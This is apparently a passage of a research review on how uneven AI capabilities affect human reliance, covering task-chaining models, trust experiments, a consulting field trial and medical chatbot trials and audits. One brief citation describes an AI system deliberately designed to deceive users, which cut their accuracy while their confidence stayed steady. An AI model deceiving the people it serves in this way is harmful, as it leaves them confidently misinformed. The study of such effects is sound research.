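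A company may also choose to leave a weak step with the AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a worker who checks only the final output of a chain and has the AI repeat the whole chain until that output is right. In their example, the AI's success rates on three steps are 95%, 30% and 90%. A person would need 25 units of time for the first step and 6 for the second, and checking the AI's output on the third takes 4. Leaving all three steps to the AI takes 4/(0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 15.6 units of the worker's time on average. Doing the first two by hand and giving only the third to the AI takes 35.4.

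This assumes that the check catches every mistake. If it missed one bad output in ten, about 22% of the outputs the worker accepted from the full chain would be wrong, compared with 1% if the AI did only the last step. A weak step in the middle therefore does little harm only if the final check catches nearly every mistake.

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions, using records of AI use, occupational data and descriptions of business processes. They found that:

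- steps done by AI tend to be next to each other
- AI is more likely to do a given step when it also does the neighbouring ones
- companies use AI for less of a process when the steps that suit it are scattered.

All three results fit the model, but they concern where people use AI and don't show whether leaving a weak step in a chain leads to more failures.

### Whether steps fail independently

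Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the independence assumption directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They gave 19 models tasks that involve fetching and changing data in simulated online services, singly and in chains of up to 20. Multiplying the single-task success rates predicts that the models would complete 41.4% of the 20-task chains, but they completed 74.4%.

Part of the difference comes from the grading. A chain counts as a success if the last task and the earlier results it depends on are correct, so a model can skip some of the work in between. The comparison also leaves out two of the eleven simulated settings because they contained chains that no model completed. With them included, the success rate on 20-task chains was 60.9%.

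Wan and colleagues think the rest reflects real skill, since a model that handles the early tasks in a setting tends to handle the later ones too. This kind of unevenness, between jobs rather than within them, raises the share of jobs completed. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of steps in half of its jobs and 91% in the other half. The average is again 95%, but it completes 64.7% of ten-step jobs, compared with 59.9% if every step had a 95% chance. Differences within a job lower that share, and a single figure for scatter doesn't distinguish the two kinds of unevenness.

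The failures were also concentrated. Of the 219 failed runs on 20-task chains in the nine remaining settings, 169 did the required work in the simulated service and then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. All but two of those 169 came from two settings. A person could take over this kind of weak step once someone had found it.

Dependence between steps can also do harm, because early mistakes may persist. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) notes that models may correct their own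 mistakes, and finds that their accuracy per step changes over a long task.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It predicts that runs will either go well or go badly wrong, and says there is no reliable way yet to tell which in advance. The percentages in the ten-step example are therefore better for comparing arrangements than for forecasting how often a real agent will fail.

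### Misjudging how capable the AI is

People can also lose by misjudging an AI system's ability. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who sets up each project, has the AI attempt it, and then reviews the result. A review lasting t hours fixes a failed attempt with probability 1 − e⁻ᵗ. The worker has a fixed number of hours and chooses t to maximize the number of successful projects, based on how good they believe the AI is.

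The table applies their formulas to a worker with 100 hours, a set-up time of one hour per project, and an AI system that really succeeds on 30% of projects:

| Worker's belief about the AI | Review per project | Projects attempted | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 1.15 hours | 46.6 | 31.8 | 14.8 |
| Succeeds on 0% | 1.15 hours | 46.6 | 36.2 | 10.4 |
| Succeeds on 30% (correct) | 0.60 hours | 62.6 | 38.5 | 24.1 |
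| Succeeds on 50% | None | 100.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |

Compared with having no AI, the worker who thinks the AI is useless still gets more done, while the one who thinks it succeeds half the time stops reviewing and gets less done.

The paradox in the title arises when a worker overestimates the AI by a large enough factor. As the AI improves, output first rises, then drops below the level without AI as the worker cuts back on reviewing, and recovers once the worker has stopped reviewing altogether. If a worker underestimates the AI, output never falls as the AI improves. Qi and Wang find that overestimation hurts the employer's profit even more, because the employer also pays for the AI on every extra project.

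All projects in this model are alike, so the loss comes only from misjudgment. Unevenness is one plausible cause. A worker who has seen the AI succeed on half the projects of one kind might expect the same success rate on another kind, where it succeeds on 30%. Experiments are needed to show whether people generalise like this.

The model also assigns a failed project a value of zero, though in medicine or law a failure might do serious harm. Even the worker with the correct belief produces 24.1 failures, compared with 14.8 without AI, because attempting more projects with less review maximizes successes. If each failure did as much harm as a success does good, and review times stayed the same, this worker would be better off without the AI, and the worker who thought it useless would do best.

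Qi and Wang leave behavioural experiments to future work. Researchers could give workers the same AI system but tell them different success rates, then measure how long they spend reviewing its output and how many errors they miss.

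## Experiments on how people judge an uneven system

People who have seen an AI system do well at one task tend to expect it to do well at the next. They also expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for AI. Experiments have measured both habits, which can lead someone to rely on a system where it is weak or ignore it where it is strong. None of these experiments compares systems with the same average accuracy but different amounts of variation across tasks.

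### Generalising from one answer

Nobody can try every question on an AI system before using it, so people try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. They write this function as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after the person has seen its answer to a different question, x′.

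Researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to get a question right, then showed them how a model had answered another question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates, on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to matter. On a balanced test set, BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted fairly well which pairs would change people's minds. It ranked a pair that changed beliefs above one that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a predictor that knew only whether the first answer was right. Wrong answers also had more influence than right ones. BERT's average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

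An example from the paper shows how such guesses can make a better model perform worse in use. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who realises the first model only does arithmetic will use it only for that and never get a wrong answer. But if a user sees the second model solve multivariable problems, they may well give it single-variable ones too, and it will get them all wrong.

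The difference comes from the shape of the two models' profiles, not their scatter. If we score arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus as 1 or 0, the profiles are 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.47. The second model causes trouble because it can do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is true of almost no one who has studied mathematics.

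Vafa and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight real models. Their score rewards high beliefs on questions a model gets right and low beliefs on questions it gets wrong. If b is the belief that the model will answer a question correctly, a correct answer adds b to the total and a wrong one adds α(1 − b). They then divide the total by the highest possible total. A larger α represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α).

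| Model | Cautious to 50% | Cautious to 90% | Cautious to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50% and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them when mistakes have serious consequences.

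The reversal in the table is very small. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong. The figures therefore mean that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it fails, and Alpaca about 61%. The division also removes any credit GPT-4 would get for failing fewer questions. The beliefs are BERT's estimates for people in general, not the beliefs of people who had used these models.

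All eight models are long obsolete. The later experiments on how people generalise each used a single AI system or a simulated one, so they can't show whether the reversal holds for newer models. They still support the broader point that people generalise in ways that don't fit AI. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

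That expectation isn't foolish, since benchmark scores do correlate strongly across models, but those correlations don't make any one model's profile even.

### Expecting AI to struggle where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested a more specific idea, that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They call this human projection. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. Adults recruited online got 67% of them right, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for humans.

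Researchers asked 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving problems of varying difficulty, and another 222 to do the same for a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, the estimates were 6.7 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, which overestimated it on the easiest problems and underestimated it on the hardest.

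Participants also saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and then revised their estimate for another. The fitted slopes imply that a success raised the revised estimate by about 13 more points if the first problem was hard rather than easy, and that a failure lowered it by about 5 more points if the first problem was easy rather than hard. Successes on hard problems therefore misled people more than failures on easy ones did.

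Another experiment tested whether people would correct themselves with practice. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI system and saw each result. They then chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

| Kind of problem | Person's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The AI succeeds equally often on easy and hard problems, so it is uneven only in comparison with people. The best choice is to give the easy problems to the person and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 successes out of 20, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for the person alone. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, someone who fully assumes that problems hard for people are also hard for AI will never settle on this split, because the AI's success on hard problems seems to prove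 that it must be better at the easy ones too.

When the researchers presented the AI as human-like and called it Morgan, 34% of 59 participants used it for everything and 55% made the best choice. When they presented the same AI as a "black box" with no human features, the figures were 15% and 73% of 58 participants. So most people learned the pattern after 60 tries, and those who used the AI for everything lost only 1.2 of 14.4 successes.

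The groups were small, and the benefit of the black box is less certain than it appears from these figures. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the use of AI for everything, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard. For the second sample, they labelled the two kinds of problem "grade school" and "high school".

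### Trust that carries over between tasks

Mathematics problems are fairly similar, but people now use the same assistant for very different jobs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant completed ten rounds of each task, for a total of 7,200 rounds across the study. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

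Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. At least part of this carry-over must come from experience, because the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left participants' own estimates out of the analysis. Some people may be optimistic about everything, which would produce the first pattern but can't explain this result, since the order was random.

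Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. This is too strict for real systems, since good performance in one area is some evidence that a model is generally capable. In this experiment, however, carry-over was bound to mislead, because anyone who had just seen the assistant get 90% right would do worse with it on the next task.

Within each task, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about 0.52 times as far as Bayes' rule requires, given how firmly they held their earlier beliefs. The researchers inferred how firmly participants held each belief from what they said they would think after one right or one wrong answer. Those replies are noisy, which tends to make the 0.52 figure too low, so people may be somewhat better at updating than it suggests.

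We can work out what both habits would do to one user. Suppose someone would normally start the grammar task expecting the assistant to be right 60% of the time. The picture task has just left their belief 40 points higher than it would otherwise have been. With a carry-over of 0.3, they start at 72% instead. Suppose also that they hold this belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. The assistant then gets three of the ten grammar questions right. By Bayes' rule, the new belief should be

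(10 × 0.72 + 3) / 20 = 0.51

That is a drop of 21 points. At 0.52 times the proper rate, the user drops only 11 points, to 61%. The same calculation gives the other three combinations:

| Starting belief | Belief after ten rounds, full updating | Belief after ten rounds, slow updating |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no carry-over) | 45% | 52% |
| 72% (with carry-over) | 51% | 61% |

The assistant's true accuracy on the grammar questions is 30%, so all four beliefs are too high, but only the belief of 61% may lead to a bad decision. If the user can get 55% of the questions right alone, and uses the assistant whenever they believe it is more accurate, a user who believes 61% will keep using it and get 30% right instead of 55%. Either habit alone would have left the belief below 55%, and the user would have gone back to answering the questions alone.

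Real participants acted on their beliefs in roughly this way, using the assistant more when they thought it was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. They also saw the correct answer after every round, which people outside a laboratory often don't. A user who can't see the assistant's mistakes will probably take longer to correct a belief carried over from another task.

### Whether errors on easy tasks put people off

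If people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks humans do, they should give up on a system sooner when it fails at simple tasks than at complex ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. Some saw errors on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

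The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. A person who is neutral about risk should bid 50 cents times the tool's chance of success, so these bids correspond to chances of 54%, 48% and 42%. The success rate participants had seen fell much further, from 90% to 50%. Bids also depend on people's caution and their confidence that they can write a good prompt, but the weak response fits the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found.

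The average bid was 23 cents after the tool made errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after it made errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was no wider after several errors than after one.

This contradicts a strong version of the projection account, in which a few silly mistakes drive users away, but not a weaker one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −1 to +3 cents, or −2 to +6 percentage points in the perceived chance of success, and includes the 5-point penalty implied by Dreyfuss and Raux's results. Anthis and colleagues had chosen 5 cents as a difference large enough to matter, and the data make an effect of that size unlikely.

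Two other results also showed signs of a small penalty. Participants' general expectations of AI fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones. People who rarely or never read about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, though this analysis was exploratory and the researchers hadn't predicted the result.

The tool's weakness was also unusually easy to notice because the ten diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, either rising or falling, so the errors came in a block. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors as long as it is clear. They propose a follow-up in which errors are random or linked to something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, and expect such errors to reduce use of the tool more. Participants in that study would be closer to the user in Gans's model who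 has no local information.

An average bid can't show whether people trusted the tool on the right tasks. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, but their average bid could match that of someone who hadn't noticed this.

Two other experiments did find that people penalise errors a human wouldn't make. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system that highlights people near railway tracks. Missing a person who was barely visible lowered the rating by about 30 points. Missing one who was easy to see lowered it by about another 12 points, so most of the penalty was for the miss itself.

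Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents unhelpful answers from a real parenting chatbot. Half the parents saw misunderstandings that a person might plausibly make, and the other half saw equally unhelpful but stranger ones. In the paper's hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. A person could reasonably misunderstand the question and explain where to install the seat, but not respond with advice on baby food.

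Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles. Only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) went on to use it. Most of the chatbot's answers are very helpful, so the parents put off by the strange ones gave up a good source of advice. Trusting the chatbot too little is also a mistake, though a less dangerous one than believing a wrong answer.

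### Following advice in a weak spot

The effects are much larger when people see a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time.

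In one experiment, participants declined to answer 44% of questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could ask an AI for advice. Another experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. In two of its four groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

| Group | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
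| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 55% | 17% | 30 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 10% | 89% | 1% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 33% | 46% | 21% | 38 |
| AI available, money at stake | 17% | 81% | 2% | 74 |

AI advice filled gaps in people's knowledge, but it must also have led some participants to give up answers they would have got right, because the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. Confidence more than doubled in the groups with no money at stake. The extra "I don't know" replies in the group without AI can't explain this increase, because even if everyone who declined had reported zero confidence, average confidence among those who answered would be only about 36.

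Participants did slightly better when money was at stake. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and got more questions right. But those with access to AI still lost an average of 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.3 cents for those without it. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. With no money at stake, the share of questions participants declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

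These figures don't measure how often AI misleads people, because the researchers chose a weak model and questions it would fail. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest one but often got the others right. The researchers didn't test whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent with a mostly accurate system.

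The experiments also don't show where the participants' trust came from. Participants didn't see the model do well at anything first. They may have carried over their trust from better systems they use every day, which would be another case of carry-over, but the researchers didn't measure this.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 32% when people used an AI system designed to deceive them, while their confidence stayed about the same. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied an AI's accuracy and found that people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident. People did not feel less sure in any of these cases as they made more mistakes, so self-doubt would not have led them to check.

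### Telling users where a system fails

One possible remedy is to tell people in advance where an AI system is weak. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) is the closest test of this. Participants labelled 30 items with help from an AI system, and some also received descriptions of how the system behaved. The descriptions significantly improved accuracy for reviews and bird pictures, but not for satellite images.

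The accuracy of participants who had the descriptions also kept rising, by about 0.6 percentage points per item for reviews and 0.3 for birds. With satellite images, they started well ahead of people who had no AI but finished at about the same level. The descriptions may therefore have given them early what others could learn by practice.

These notes covered one system's behaviour on the task at hand, which is much more specific than a capability profile. Biswas and colleagues recommend showing users a separate reliability figure for each kind of task, which is closer to a profile, but they didn't test the idea.

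### Varying scatter alone

There is good evidence that people carry trust over from one task to another, but it doesn't follow that a more uneven system causes more harm. Testing that would require comparing systems with the same average accuracy that differ in how much their accuracy varies across tasks.

Anthis and colleagues came closest, because the easy-error and hard-error groups saw the same number of errors. After five errors, the easy-error group had seen the tool fail all the simpler diagrams and complete all the complex ones, and the hard-error group had seen the reverse. Both groups therefore saw the same average success rate and the same spread of success rates, and differed only in which type of diagram the tool failed. Biswas and colleagues varied accuracy between tasks, but every participant saw the same accuracy levels of 30%, 60% and 90%.

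A small change to that second experiment would fill the gap. One group could work with an assistant that is right 60% of the time on all three tasks, and another with one that is right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. The researchers would also shuffle which task gets which accuracy, so that an effect of scatter couldn't be an effect of grammar or pictures. The table gives the share of right answers for a participant who gets 50% right alone on every task:

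| How the participant uses the assistant | Even assistant | Uneven assistant |
|---|---|---|
| For everything | 60% | 60% |
| Only where it is better than they are | 60% | 67% |
| For everything except the uneven assistant's best task | 57% | 47% |

In the first row, the participant with the uneven assistant relies on it for a task where it is usually wrong, but gets as many answers right overall as the participant with the even assistant. Total accuracy therefore doesn't reveal this misplaced trust, and an experimenter who measured only the trust could wrongly infer that it reduced accuracy. The participant with the uneven assistant would be worse off, despite the equal accuracy, if mistakes on the 30% task were more serious than mistakes on the others.

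## Field experiments and trials in high-stakes work

In realistic trials, consultants, patients and health professionals have all made worse decisions with AI than without it. This can happen because the model has a weak spot, because the user and the model fail to give each other the necessary information, or because the user accepts a wrong answer they could have rejected. Only the weak spot is a matter of uneven capabilities, and it usually does harm because someone accepts the wrong answer.

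### The consultant experiment

In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. They published the results as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

In one exercise, consultants had to develop and market a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). Consultants who had done poorly on an initial assessment gained the most.

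The researchers chose the other exercise, a brand strategy case, because it was beyond what GPT-4 could do. Finding the right answer required combining figures in a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the clues. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the answer right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview. The average for the two AI groups was 19 percentage points lower than for the group without AI.

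GPT-4's weak spot was handling the interview notes, and the Harvard Business School study attributes the consultants' errors to over-reliance on it. Assuming GPT-4 corrected nobody who would have been wrong alone, it misled about 16% of the consultants who would otherwise have been right, and about 29% of those given the overview. Most consultants who would have been right alone therefore still got the right answer. Poor communication may also have contributed, since a consultant who pointed GPT-4 to the right interview might have got a better answer, but there is no way to tell from the scores.

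The training clearly didn't help, but it may not have hurt either. If the consultants were split evenly between the exercises and groups, each group had about 126 people on this case, and the 95% interval for the 10.6-point difference between the two AI groups runs from about −1 to 22 points.

This experiment can't prove that jaggedness is dangerous, though it is often taken as proof. Every consultant with AI used the same model, so the experiment couldn't test whether more uneven capabilities lead to more errors. A model that was equally bad at everything could have caused the same drop on this case. The researchers also picked the case because GPT-4 failed on it, so the 19-point drop doesn't measure how often consultants run into such cases in a normal week. The result is older than its 2026 publication date suggests, and it doesn't show whether a current model would miss the same clues.

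### Patients describing their symptoms

Communication mattered much more when members of the public asked chatbots about medical problems. Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having one of ten medical problems (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Participants listed the conditions they suspected and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the full written scenarios directly to the models.

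| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

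On average, the models identified the condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario. That fell to 69% when a person had to describe the problem, and at most 35% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition. Despite the models' accuracy on their own, people did worse with them than the control group, which used a search engine or their own knowledge and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

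Both the participants and the models contributed to this result. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and in 9 of those the participant never supplied it. One model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

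Participants also had trouble picking out the models' correct suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with 39% of those in participants' final lists. Many people dropped a correct suggestion, so they weren't simply deferring to the models.

The models were weaker at judging what level of care was needed. On their own, they were right only 56% of the time, while participants were right about 43% of the time, with or without a chatbot. Compared with the control group, the models alone were far ahead at naming conditions but only about 13 points ahead at judging urgency, which is arguably what a worried person most needs to know.

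*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the gap between what a patient says and what a model needs. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new patients, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

A much larger trial, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a chatbot can do the same. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Clinicians checked the chatbots' lists for 517 participants who had reported a diagnosis from a health professional. In those cases, the four interviewing chatbots were on average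 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. It made no significant difference whether they followed the standard questions from medical training or chose their own.

Since only the instructions differed, this is good evidence that communication causes errors, and that a developer can reduce them without teaching the model more medicine. The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, though the clinicians couldn't ask questions. A list counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among its five suggestions. This doesn't show whether users understood the list or acted sensibly on it, which is where Bean and colleagues found the largest loss.

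Interviewing is itself a skill, so poor communication can also partly reflect a weakness in a model's capabilities. *MentalHospital* (2026) compares 12 models with 8 experts and 14 trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models scored below the experts on professional interviewing (3.72 versus 4.25) but above them on expressed empathy (2.16 versus 1.22). *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that models can identify what to ask but that their training does not reward asking it. The Fitbit result fits this explanation, because a few instructions were enough to elicit the questions.

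Simulated patients would be cheaper to study, but they may be misleading. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models' accuracy changed by at most 6 percentage points when they conversed with an unbiased simulated patient, but fell markedly when the patient had a cognitive bias. But when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulated participants identified a relevant condition 61% of the time and found different scenarios hard than real people did. Scores on exam questions about the same conditions didn't predict real people's results either.

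### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can isolate deference to AI by inserting errors into its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

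Doctors given error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7) for reasoning and 18.3 points for the doctor's first-choice diagnosis. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first choice. Consulting the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in each group did so.

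There was no group without AI, so part of the difference between the groups is the benefit of good advice that the second group didn't get. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without advice. Correct advice greatly increased the chance of a correct decision, and incorrect advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

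Experience helps people catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
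|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The radiologists had first seen a run of correct suggestions, as a user of an uneven model might after starting with tasks it does well. But every radiologist saw that run, so the study can't show how much it contributed to their errors.

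Deferring to AI can still be rational. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students in which 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with AI and 32.4% without. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with AI chose the right diagnosis and none of the others did. Those students were right to accept the advice, but if it had been wrong, they would have had little knowledge of their own to check it against.

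Professionals can also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. A later trial found a modest benefit. So the effect of a model's weak spot on patients depends heavily on how doctors use the tool, which a capability profile can't measure.

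### Where health chatbots fail

An audit without human users removes both communication and deference, and leaves only the model's weak spots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and within weeks about 40 million people were using it daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how well it judged urgency. They wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, such as by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. Half the cases had a single correct level of care:

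| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | Too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | Not urgent enough |

An average over these cases would hide that the tool was least accurate at the two extremes. Sending a healthy person to a doctor wastes time, while telling someone in danger to wait a day could kill them.

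The 52% emergency figure comes from only two conditions, each written with and without test results. ChatGPT Health gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack, but in only 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It made no such errors in 128 other responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Pooling all six conditions would reduce the rate to 17%. A single score for "emergencies" therefore depends mostly on which emergencies the evaluator includes, so the useful finding is the weakness with asthma.

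In one response about asthma, the tool identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of breathing trouble, but concluded that it didn't prove respiratory failure. The response included the relevant fact but gave the wrong advice, and a patient might well be convinced because the explanation seemed sensible.

The tool also failed unpredictably on some cases that were nearly identical to ones it handled well. It showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when a patient described suicidal thoughts with a specific method in mind, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case. Even a longtime user of the product could not have anticipated this.

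### Results with newer models

Later tests suggest that some weaknesses shrank and others shifted, but they also show how much the answer format affects the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required each answer to be a single letter from A to D and banned clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of all 60 cases to six general models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

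With the original format, the six models gave insufficiently urgent advice in 8 of 48 emergency responses (17%), all on the asthma case without test results. ChatGPT Health had made one error on the basic versions of the four emergency cases, on the asthma case *with* test results. Asthma seems to be the weak point in both sets of results, but in different versions of the case, though a single response from ChatGPT Health is little evidence of that difference.

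When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the error rate rose to 50%, compared with 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases by choosing a letter. Every free answer scored as an error advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency. Many answers also told the patient to go straight to hospital if certain signs appeared, and a doctor judged 20 of 23 sampled answers to be safe. These may be reasonable replies in an ongoing conversation, but a patient who misjudges the signs would still get to hospital late.

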